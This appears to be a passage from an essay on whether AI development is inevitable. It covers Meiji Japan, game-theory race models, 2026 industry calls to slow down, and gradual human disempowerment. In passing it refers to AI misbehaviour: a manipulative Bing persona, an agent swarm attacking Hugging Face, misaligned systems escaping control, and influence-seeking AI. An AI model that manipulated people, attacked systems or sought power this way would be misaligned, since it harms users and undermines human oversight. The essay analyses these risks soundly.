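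The strongest resistance came from two other domains, Satsuma and Chōshū, where many samurai wanted to expel the foreigners. In 1863 British warships bombarded Satsuma's capital, and a year later a fleet from four Western countries destroyed Chōshū's coastal guns. Both domains then bought Western weapons, reorganised their troops, and in 1868 overthrew the shogunate in the name of the fifteen-year-old emperor Meiji. Men who had set out to drive away the West later ran a government that sent missions to study Western factories, schools and armies. The new state introduced conscription in 1873, banned samurai in 1876 from wearing swords in public unless they were on official duty, and defeated Russia in 1905.

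The shogunate's order had existed largely to keep the samurai on top, and 23 years after Perry's arrival their privileges were gone. A slow change in Japanese taste can hardly explain this, so the case is good evidence for Dafoe's mechanism even without the lost guns. Japan's later history also shows that outside force can make a society refuse a technology. Enomoto writes that the country's strict modern gun laws began with the American-led occupation after 1945, which set out to disarm a defeated population.

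China faced much the same pressure as Japan and fared worse. *Best Practices and Elite Belief* (Haym and Motin, 2025) asks why Meiji Japan modernised its state when Qing China failed, which is hard to explain by outside threats alone. China also bought arsenals and steamships, but it lost a war to Japan in 1895, and the dynasty fell in 1912. Competition made it dangerous for either country to stay as it was, but it didn't determine which would adapt well, so the theory that countries must adapt or lose predicts little about any particular country.

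### How long a refusal can last

In Dafoe's view, Japan's choice lasted only until the West chose to force a different one. Being surrounded by sea gave Japan time, and Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, doubted that a country on the open steppes of Asia could have safely fallen so far behind. It also helped that a single government could enforce its rules throughout the country. If the domains had still been at war, each would have wanted the best guns it could buy.

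Such protection weakens as rivals grow stronger. Suppose a country starts level with its strongest rival and can hold out until that rival is D times as strong. If the rival's relative strength grows by a fraction g each year, the country can keep refusing for log(D) / log(1 + g) years.

| Rival's yearly gain | Country can resist a rival twice as strong | Country can resist a rival ten times as strong |
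|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 years | 231 years |
| 2% | 35 years | 116 years |
| 10% | 7 years | 24 years |
| 100% | 1 year | 3.3 years |

The inputs are invented, so one figure's closeness to Japan's two centuries is a coincidence. The pattern is more useful than any single figure. Making a country five times harder to conquer only roughly triples the time it has, and a rival that gains faster can overcome the same protection in a few years. People can therefore remain free to refuse a slow technology for generations, although they may lose that freedom in the end. Capability that doubled every year, if it turned into power over others, would leave very little time even for a country protected by a wide sea.

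But rivals don't always use their strength. Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined in the modern era, and Wiblin pointed out that Britain, which has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, hardly plans its cities around the fear of invasion. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023 and faced higher energy costs, but no rival attacked it. Competitive pressure to adopt a technology is strongest where the technology brings a decisive advantage and somebody intends to use that advantage, and both conditions need checking in each case.

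### Who gains from calling it inevitable

Critics of determinism worry instead that the people who call a technology inevitable are the ones working to bring it about. If a technology will arrive whatever anyone does, voters have nothing to decide. The sociologist Taylor Dotson (2015) notes that scholars have long recognised an antidemocratic slant in determinism, and he extends the criticism to "permissionless innovation", a slogan popular in Silicon Valley.

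Recent studies of how AI executives write give this some support. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compares two essays from the autumn of 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and a much longer one by Amodei. Altman presents AI as the next stage after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages, and sums up a long series of expensive bets as "deep learning worked". Amodei says he dislikes AI leaders who talk like prophets, then forecasts the defeat of most diseases and a doubling of the human lifespan. Both essays admit to risks before moving on to the benefits, and neither mentions competitors or revenue. Barkett argues that this makes decisions by particular firms look like the next step in history, and makes the firms look indispensable to it.

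The quotations are less one-sided than this reading suggests. Altman writes that the path is paved with computing power, energy "and human will". Amodei hedges when he says that humanity was heading towards democracy, if "not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". Barkett also acknowledges that close reading can't show whether the essays persuaded anyone.

In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) labelled, sentence by sentence, 14 texts that seven AI executives and investors published between 2017 and 2025. Ten of the texts combined a near-utopian future with the idea that technology is the main or inevitable driver of progress. Thirteen acknowledged risks, then justified or resolved them in ways that favoured more technology. The remaining text, a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, acknowledged no risks.

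His label for technology as the driver of progress covers "essential" and "primary" as well as "inevitable", so the count overstates how often these writers claimed that nobody could stop AI. They also differed a good deal, even though they shared an interest in selling AI. Amodei's 2023 remarks on his company's safety policy scored strongly against the doctrine, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft moved away from it after ChatGPT appeared, while five of the seven authors moved towards it.

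People who don't sell AI also write this way. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) examines one text each from Andreessen, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI could cause human extinction, and from the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies AI's present harms to marginalised people. It finds a form of determinism in all three. This is a loose use of the word, because two of the texts warn that things will go badly unless people act, and that warning would make no sense if the outcome were fixed.

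Dafoe works for a company that builds AI, so he has an obvious interest in this theory. He published it years before he joined, and a theory isn't false because it suits its author's employer, but readers may reasonably hold it to a higher standard. When the interviewer raised this concern, he answered that people who want to change history will waste their effort unless they have an accurate idea of what will resist them.

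His account can concede more than that. He holds that the closer one looks, the more choice one finds, and a chief executive deciding what to train next year is about as close a case as there is. Competition between ways of life over decades doesn't show that a given company must release a given model in a given month, so an executive can't use it to excuse that decision.

Claims that AI is inevitable can also add to the pressure to adopt it. People adopt early because they expect their rivals to, so an influential person who says that AI is coming regardless gives everyone else a reason to hurry. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite research on policy papers from China, the United States, France and Germany, all of which described AI as inevitable, and the investments that followed needed returns. People therefore create some of the pressure themselves, and they could reduce it by being less certain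 that their rivals will adopt.

Dafoe can't accept that exposing the rhetoric would be enough, and Barkett doesn't quite claim that it would. Barkett attributes the similarity of the two essays partly to the position of their writers, which pushes them to talk this way whatever their personalities. This is a structural explanation, close to Dafoe's. It leads Barkett to want public forums in which companies would have to present their plans as choices and their interests as interests. There, "somebody else will build it anyway" would become a factual claim about particular rivals, which others could check, as the shogun's officials could check Perry's claim by counting his ships.

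## Why AI developers do not slow down alone

An executive who says "somebody else will build it anyway" claims that rivals will build the technology and assumes that the company should therefore build it too. The assumption isn't always correct. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can show when it is.

### The race as a game

Suppose two developers are working towards a prize worth 10. If both wait until their systems are safe, they share it and get 5 each. If one races while the other waits, the racer takes all 10. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 5 on average. But if either races, there is a 10% chance of a disaster that harms both. A loss of 30 each would therefore lower both developers' average results by 3, and a loss of 100 each would lower them by 10.

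| Cost of the disaster to each | The developer | Result if the rival waits | Result if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | waits | 5 | -3 |
| 30 | races | 7 | 2 |
| 100 | waits | 5 | -10 |
| 100 | races | 0 | -5 |

If the disaster means a loss of 30, each developer does better by racing, whatever the rival does. Both race and end up with 2 each, when they could have had 5 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) used the term for the AI companies in July.

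If the loss from the disaster is 100, each developer does best by waiting if its rival waits and racing if its rival races. Both waiting and both racing are therefore stable, because neither developer gains by switching alone. To wait, each developer now needs to trust the other to wait too.

Racing always adds 5 to a developer's share of the prize. It also adds 10 in expected damage if the rival waits, but none if the rival races, because the danger then already exists. So waiting is the better choice when the developer thinks the rival is more than 50% likely to wait. That threshold falls to 25% if the disaster would do 200 in damage, and to 5% at 1,000. If the damage would be below 50, waiting is never better, however much the developer trusts the rival. A worse disaster therefore reduces the trust needed for restraint, unless the developer is certain that the rival will race, in which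 case the size of the disaster does not affect the decision.

The example also assumes that a second racer adds nothing to the danger. If each racer independently brought a 10% chance of disaster, two would bring a 19% chance. If a disaster meant a loss of 100, a developer joining a race already under way would gain 5 but add an expected loss of 9, so it would do better to wait even if its rival didn't. "They'll do it anyway" is therefore a much weaker excuse if every new dangerous system adds to the harm than if the first one does all of it.

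### Two formal models

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models AI development as a race between teams. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if a rival wins safely. Enmity runs from 0 (the team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (losing is as bad as a disaster).

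When two teams know each other's skill, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader were any more careful, the other team would do better by cutting its own safety and overtaking. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity lowers that chance to 60%, and at an enmity of 0.2 the leader can be completely safe without being overtaken.

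Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more teams and more enmity between them can both raise the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, the danger also grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's abilities, because teams that know they are nearly level can see that cutting corners on safety could decide who wins.

Tan (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which models two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence. The first to deploy pays an investment cost I. With probability π, its system is safe and it gains V, while the follower gets almost nothing. Otherwise, a disaster occurs and both players lose D. Tan assumes that π starts at zero and rises with time spent on safety research, quickly at first and then more slowly.

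A player will deploy as soon as leading is worth more than following. The expected loss from disaster is the same in both cases, so it cancels, and the player deploys once V exceeds I/π. A player with no rival would weigh the disaster and wait until V exceeded (I + (1 − π)D)/π. A planner who counted both players' losses would replace D with 2D and wait longer still. With I at 10 and π at 0.9, the thresholds are:

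| Disaster costs each player | Racing player deploys at | Player with no rival deploys at | Planner deploys at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | 22 | 33 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 122 | 233 |

Tan calls the gap between the first two thresholds the "suicide region". Players in this region deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so, and a worse disaster makes the region larger.

The algebra is correct, but the result depends on the players' options. Tan compares leading with following, so somebody always deploys and the players cannot both hold back. This amounts to assuming that the rival will certainly race. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before the race begins. In their model, mutual restraint becomes stable once the expected cost of disaster exceeds the advantage of going first, as it does in the example with a cost of 100.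 Tan replies that the race has already started and that a rival will now accelerate by default. The two models therefore differ mostly on a factual question, whether rivals can still influence one another.

Tan also assumes that second place is worth almost nothing. This isn't true of today's models, since several companies a few months apart have all built large businesses. It might become true of a system powerful enough to give its owner lasting dominance, but then Tan's result would apply only to that system.

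### Changing the payoffs

The race in Tan's model gets worse if each player thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose a player believes that its own system has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's only 80%, and that a disaster would mean a loss of 100. Getting there first is then worth an extra 10, because it replaces a riskier system with a safer one. This lowers the value at which the player deploys from 11 to zero. Tan calls the extra 10 a "saviour premium". It grows with the loss from a disaster, so the players who fear disaster most have the strongest reason to hurry. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Musk and Altman, who have each justified competing by presenting the alternatives as less safe, though they can't all be right about one another.

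Penalties for racing encourage developers to wait. At a disaster cost of 30 in the two-developer game, a fine of 3 on whoever races would make mutual waiting stable, and a fine of more than 5 would make waiting the better choice whatever the rival did. In Tan's model, a liability of 2D on the player who deploys makes the threshold in the race match the planner's. The penalty has to be collected before any disaster, since nobody may be left to collect it afterwards. Tan therefore proposes that developers deposit money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. Tan concedes that no company or state could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but a smaller deposit would still raise the threshold.

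Developers have less to fear from coming second if the prize is shared. The follower would need a third of the value if a disaster meant a loss of 100, and nearly half if the loss were 1,000.

Verification, meaning reliable checks on what rivals are doing, has mixed effects. It helps most when both developers would wait if they trusted each other, because it gives them a reason for that trust. It doesn't help at a cost of 30, where each would race even if it knew the other was waiting. In Tan's model, a leader can take its time if checks show that its rival is years behind, but checks showing that a rival is about to finish may cause the developer behind to sprint. This fits the earlier finding that information can be dangerous, and it is why Tan recommends combining verification with prize-sharing.

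### Is the rival really racing?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing serves nobody, including the likely winner. They write mainly about states. They oppose the view that a country should race because powerful AI is coming soon, whoever controls it could dominate everyone else, it matters a great deal who that is, and other countries are racing or soon will be. On this view, countries face a prisoner's dilemma in which the worst outcome for each is to hold back alone.

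Critics of the case for racing accept most of it at first but argue that its supporters have undercounted the dangers. Besides losing control of a misaligned system, a racing country risks the winner misusing its power, a collapse after many smaller disruptions, and a gradual transfer of power to AI. It also risks preventive war, since a country that expects a rival to dominate it has a reason to attack first. These dangers rest on different assumptions, so someone who rejects one still has to consider the others.

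If Tan is right, adding more shared dangers makes no difference, because they all cancel out. Preventive war is an exception because an attack would fall mainly on the country that was racing, so it works more like Tan's private liability. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also dispute the assumption behind the cancellation. They accept that racing might be justified if an opponent were certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and that a country's behaviour affects what its opponents do. They therefore recommend cooperation, and perhaps carefully designed deterrence.

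Their argument is strongest where the expected damage is large and a rival would respond to restraint. It doesn't quite justify the claim that racing is in no one's interest. With a cost of 30, racing is plainly in a competitor's interest, however trustworthy its rival is. They also wrote in 2025 that they did not think an AGI race was under way yet, but it is hard to say now that the companies are not racing.

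In the preliminary paper *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) argues the opposite, that AI development is a deeper trap than nuclear weapons were. One of the paper's conditions for a coordination failure is that each player must do worse by holding back, whatever the others do. That condition fails in the example with a cost of 100. Dasdan's test case is the growth in Russia and Ukraine's use of drones from dozens to thousands a month within two years. Those countries were already at war with each other, so their behaviour is poor evidence about rivals who could still both choose to wait.

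### People in a laboratory race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race like this. They paired online participants as rival companies and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved the company one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 units, and tied players split them. But a winner could lose everything, and the chance of this depended on how often they had chosen Unsafe. For a winner who always chose it, the chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

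Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful and that a general taste for risk would make them less careful. The data supported neither prediction. People chose Unsafe often in every version, and as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%.

The rules partly explain this. Against an opponent who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe round was enough to win. In a nine-round game with the 90% maximum, that round carried only a 10% chance of losing everything and raised the expected payoff from 59 units to about 99. Choosing Unsafe every time would have lowered the expected payoff to about 12. A company can be similarly tempted to skip one precaution, even when skipping all of them would be ruinous.

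After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns and found most clearly that players copied their rivals. Among players who were level in the race and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence is weaker for the title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe choices. A player's position in the race was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another, and its effect depended on the player's own last move.

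Everyone in the experiment had a competitor, so it can't show how much competition increased risk-taking. The disaster hit only the winner, so the experiment doesn't test Tan's cancellation either. It does suggest that players in a race copy each other. Players were also more likely to switch to Safe after a rival had played Safe, so restraint may spread too, at least between two people who can see each other's choices.

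### The calls to slow down

In 2026, AI developers began asking for a collective way to slow down. In June, Anthropic proposed a global agreement to pause or slow frontier model development (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control*, 2026). In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It describes each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

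The signatories asked the American government to support international work on the tools for a slowdown, in case one ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), but they did not ask for a slowdown itself. That is a sensible request from people who think they are in the game with a cost of 100, where verification could be enough to make waiting stable. OpenAI helped shape the wording, according to Axios, and Altman said he had discussed the need to pace development with White House officials.

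Amodei (2026) went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a more capable version of the agent swarm that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He feared such a swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

Amodei saw little sense in a pause when others proposed one in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He now thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. In Tan's terms, he believes a year of waiting adds much more safety than it used to. Even if he is right, a developer who expects a rival to deploy first still can't get that added safety by waiting.

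Amodei proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting the evaluators, and his main rivals responded within days. In Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*, Altman agrees that "we need to pace the frontier" and promises the same access at OpenAI, Musk writes "Dario is right", and Hassabis sees a "right path forward" but says details remain to be settled. Staff also added to the pressure. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that two Anthropic employees had recently resigned with warnings about safety, and that one of them said the companies were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control".

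Support of this kind is weak evidence of willingness to slow down. In a prisoner's dilemma every player wants the others to stop, so a competitor can say that everyone should slow down without giving anything up, whether or not it is sincere. Altman's promise of access for evaluators is stronger evidence, because outsiders can see whether he keeps it.

On 30 November the heads of the leading companies spoke out again, within hours of one another. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would, among other things, require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Altman and his OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) noted that eleven weeks after the first essay there were still no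 new laws, only a voluntary accord.

Tan had predicted that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", would not make developers cooperate unless it led to rules that changed the payoffs. Many people expect such a disaster to be enough. The Hugging Face attack changed what executives asked for, and OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, but the attack hasn't produced binding rules so far. Five months is a short time for legislation, so this is only early evidence for Tan's prediction.

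### Unable or unwilling

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, replied to the September essay that companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down, as Bolt (2026) summarised it in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*.

Sacks is right about any one company acting alone, but the executives' argument is about what happens to a company that slows down while its rivals don't. A law would bind the rivals too. Companies may also need government help to slow down together, because competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" for this kind of reason. Still, the companies could do more without a law than they have done. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the July statement and added that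 he would like developers to start designing ways to slow down voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

In November Sacks accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", which means getting the government to write rules that favour the companies it regulates. He argued that safety rules impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that small developers can't. His arithmetic is sound, since a $10 million audit would be negligible for a company with tens of billions in revenue but would use up a startup's whole budget.

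But the law Amodei outlined would cover only frontier companies, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The waiting period would also restrict whoever has the most capable model and give followers time to catch up. A company trying to protect its lead would be unlikely to choose that rule. Capture could still happen later, for example if the companies helped set the threshold for "frontier". Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, shares some of the Trump administration's suspicion. He called Trump a fool for saying that no regulation was needed, but warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. A rule can benefit its sponsors and also make everyone safer, so their motives don't settle whether it would work.

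Amodei's own essay is better evidence of unwillingness, because it calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He judges a pause infeasible because of rivals, but he would still consider it undesirable if they all agreed to stop. He thinks authoritarian states mustn't get there first, but he also thinks that AI can be built safely and that its benefits are great, which are reasons to continue even without competitors. By his account, competition explains why Anthropic doesn't go more slowly, but not why it is building these systems in the first place.

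People inside the companies also disagree about whether to slow down. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones. The companies don't slow down partly because the people who decide for them don't want to.

### What one company can afford

Some companies have still shown restraint. Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company is also moving more than 100 people from its main capabilities teams to safety work. It has barred each newly trained frontier model from research on its successors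 for 14 days. Grande (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* that the leaders of both companies pointed to recent decisions to pause the testing or release of models that fell short of their safety standards.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a field where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival's models kept doubling their time horizon every four months, that horizon would grow by about 27% in six weeks. That is a real disadvantage, but a leading company can survive it. The 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants in law. The race models predict such a short wait from a company that would slow down further if its rivals did, but a company that simply preferred a short wait would do the same.

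Investors don't seem to have minded the delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, noted that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's price is weak evidence, and investors may have been reacting to something else in the announcement. But if a short delay were as dangerous to a company as the executives suggested, its shares would have been more likely to fall.

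It isn't clear yet whether rivals will follow. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, contrasts Anthropic's caution with Google's release of four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Those releases came before Anthropic's announcement, so they don't show how Google will respond to it. Amodei presents the measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, which leaves Anthropic free to drop them if nobody else joins. According to Fernández Domingos and Han's model, the players in the experiment who did best at the highest risk would have used a similar strategy, starting with Safe and then copying the rival.

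Critics of Anthropic object that its restraint is part of a strategy that also speeds up the AI race. Amodei's strategy, which he calls the "Race to the Top", is to set a good example and let competition for staff and customers push other companies to match it. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that the strategy works best when Anthropic is at the front, and that being there speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic thereby encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. Whether the better practices justify the faster race depends on how good they are, and thezvi considers them badly inadequate.

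## What changes when institutions need people less

Like AI developers, other organisations are under pressure from rivals. A bank that has people check every loan may lose customers to one whose AI system decides in seconds, and ministries and armies face similar choices. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) concludes that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system ever escapes or seizes power. This could happen simply because organisations stop using people for work that machines do better or more cheaply.

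Their argument has six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems broadly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep these systems on course deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems run on human work and thought.
3. If the systems come to need less human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
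4. Where the systems already reward things that harm people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift away from what people want, people may become unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to survive.

Kulveit and colleagues apply "alignment" to societies as well as to AI, meaning the degree to which an economy or government satisfies what people want. Every AI system in their account could do exactly what its owner asks, so their argument doesn't depend on the influence-seeking systems in Christiano's story.

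### Influence that comes from being needed

Kulveit and colleagues use a cup of coffee to show how people influence the economy without trying. Farmers, shippers and baristas mostly work for their own reasons, yet anyone in a rich country can buy coffee, because coffee drinkers have money. They have it mainly because they are paid to work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP (the value of everything a country produces in a year), and payments for labour about 60%. Some people also steer the economy on purpose, through strikes and boycotts, but ordinary purchases have a much larger effect.

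Governments need people to pay taxes, fight and staff offices. Following the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues trace public schools and the vote partly to governments' need for skilled workers and willing soldiers. Dictators also need people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. In August 1991 the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed.

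Customs and beliefs depend on people to spread them, so a belief that ruins its followers tends to die out with them. The Shakers, an American sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century and now have a handful. This limit wouldn't apply to ideas that AI systems produce and pass on to other AI systems. Sydney, the volatile, sometimes manipulative personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed in 2023, is already a small example. Stories about it entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies now take on the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

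But people gain influence from being needed only if they can leave or refuse to work. Foreigners make up nearly nine tenths of the population of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates and do most of the work there, but have almost no political voice. Slaves also had little influence, even though their owners depended on them completely.

People can also have influence without being needed. Pensioners in rich democracies no longer work or serve in armies, yet governments rarely dare to cut their pensions, because old people vote. This seriously challenges the claim that votes lose their force once a government can do without the voters. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that these governments still depend on the pensioners' children, who expect pensions of their own. No country has tested whether elections still work when the government needs almost nobody.

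The closest precedents are rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens. Saudi Arabia doesn't tax its citizens' wages and has no elected parliament, and Kulveit and colleagues use such states as evidence that a government that needs its people less listens to them less. Political scientists disagree about how much oil is to blame for the lack of democracy. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil-rich countries tend to be less democratic, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found in 2011 that growing reliance on oil had not made them less democratic. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one. If AI makes established democracies rich, Norway may be the better precedent, but it still relies on its citizens' work and taxes.

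### From the payroll to the law

The easiest way to assess the claim that trouble spreads between systems is to follow one chain of effects, starting with a company's choice between an employee and an AI system. Competition pushes the company towards the AI system if it is cheaper, and the law often does too. An American employer pays a payroll tax of 7.65% on most wages and must follow rules on minimum pay and safety, none of which apply to software. Once companies expect to automate a job, they stop training people for it, and students stop preparing for it. The job then becomes harder to give back to people, as with the dam specialists in the earlier example.

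The next link is tax. Income and payroll taxes on individuals raise more than four fifths of American federal revenue. Suppose a country taxes wages at 30% and profits at 20%, and compare three versions of its economy:

| | Output | Wages | Tax on wages | Tax on profits | Share of revenue from wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do most of the work | 100 | 60 | 18 | 8 | 69% |
| AI does most of it, and wages hold up | 300 | 60 | 18 | 48 | 27% |
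| AI does nearly all of it, and wages collapse | 300 | 15 | 4.5 | 57 | 7% |

In the second version, workers earn as much as in the first, but the government has two and a half times the revenue. A general strike would stop nearly everything the government taxes in the first version, but in the second it would cost the government about a quarter of its revenue if the machines kept running.

Workers lose political influence when institutions need them less. The government has less reason to keep them educated, healthy and content, and it risks less by restricting their freedom. If it also automates its police and army, no unit can refuse an order, as the KGB's Alpha unit did during the 1991 Soviet coup attempt. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI surveillance might let a government break up protests before they start.

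Government rules are the last thing to change. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, and a government that depends on taxes from those companies has a reason to listen. It may then make replacing workers even cheaper, which gives the next company more reason to do it, and the process repeats.

Each link is plausible, but the numbers in the table depend on choices that a government can change. For example, it could tax profits at 40% and spend the money on schools. The machines' owners are also citizens with votes and interests of their own. The chain therefore shows influence moving from workers to owners, which is an old problem. It becomes a loss for people in general only if there are very few owners, or if they also lose control of what they own.

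### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay as rich as before or become richer, but make fewer and fewer of the decisions, as in the second row of the table. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet their basic needs in an economy that is still rich by ordinary measures, as might happen in the third row.

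Relative disempowerment would be easy to miss, because output, health and public services could all improve. Politicians might still win elections and pass laws while relying on AI systems to draft the laws and explain what they mean. In culture, Kulveit and colleagues compare humanity's future position to that of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art is in some ways more vigorous than ever while their cultures remain marginal within modern states. They admit that this cultural outcome is "not obviously bad in and of itself", but object that people would have lost the ability to change course if they came to dislike where they were heading.

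Absolute disempowerment requires more explanation, since a very rich economy could feed everyone at little cost. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI companies might outbid people for land and energy, and that suppliers might stop making goods for customers with little money. A small tax on AI profits could prevent both. Their scenario therefore requires people to lose their political influence first, so that nobody able to impose the tax has a reason to. This makes the weakening of the vote the most important step in the argument, and the pensioners are a counterexample to it.

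### Who owns the machines

Economists often reply that people don't have to live on wages. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 2018 that workers could lose from automation, but that everyone could gain if the winners compensated the losers. People might own shares in the companies that use AI, or governments might tax those companies and pay everyone an income. Either could let people lose work without losing their income. If ownership were wide enough, it would also protect people's political voice, because the government would still depend on citizens as owners.

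Ownership is concentrated at present, with the richest tenth of American households holding close to 90% of household-owned shares. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that owning capital protects anyone for long when technology changes quickly. They cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who pointed out that the English landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The comparison supports relative disempowerment better than absolute disempowerment, because most landowners stayed rich and they still dominated British cabinets a century after the first factories opened. But they had that century to adapt, and they could invest in railways and marry into industrial families.

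Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistribution moves the problem from the economy to the state, because people would live on payments from a government that no longer depends on them. Alaska has some experience of this. Since 1982 it has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, cut the payment by about half to save money, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Two years later voters elected Mike Dunleavy, who had promised full payments, but this did not restore them, and the dividend has stayed below the amount set by the old formula ever since. Residents have still received something every year, which is far from absolute disempowerment.

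Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents on the economy, also doubts that cash is enough. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that he wants governments to use the gains from AI to create jobs in care, education and public services, because a tight job market lets workers turn down bad offers. These jobs would preserve more influence than cash if people do the work better than machines. But if a government pays for them only out of kindness, the workers depend on it much as people living on cash payments would.

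### Jobs and pay so far

If this chain of effects has begun, it should appear first in hiring and pay. According to Irwin and Brown, a November 2026 report found that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million (4.5%) fewer than if they had kept growing as they did from 2005 to 2019. Their number has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Companies are mostly leaving jobs unfilled rather than dismissing people. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average, while in the economy as a whole it barely changed.

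The report comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI. RAISE US has a reason to treat the problem as serious. Its partners include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*), which have a reason to treat it as manageable.

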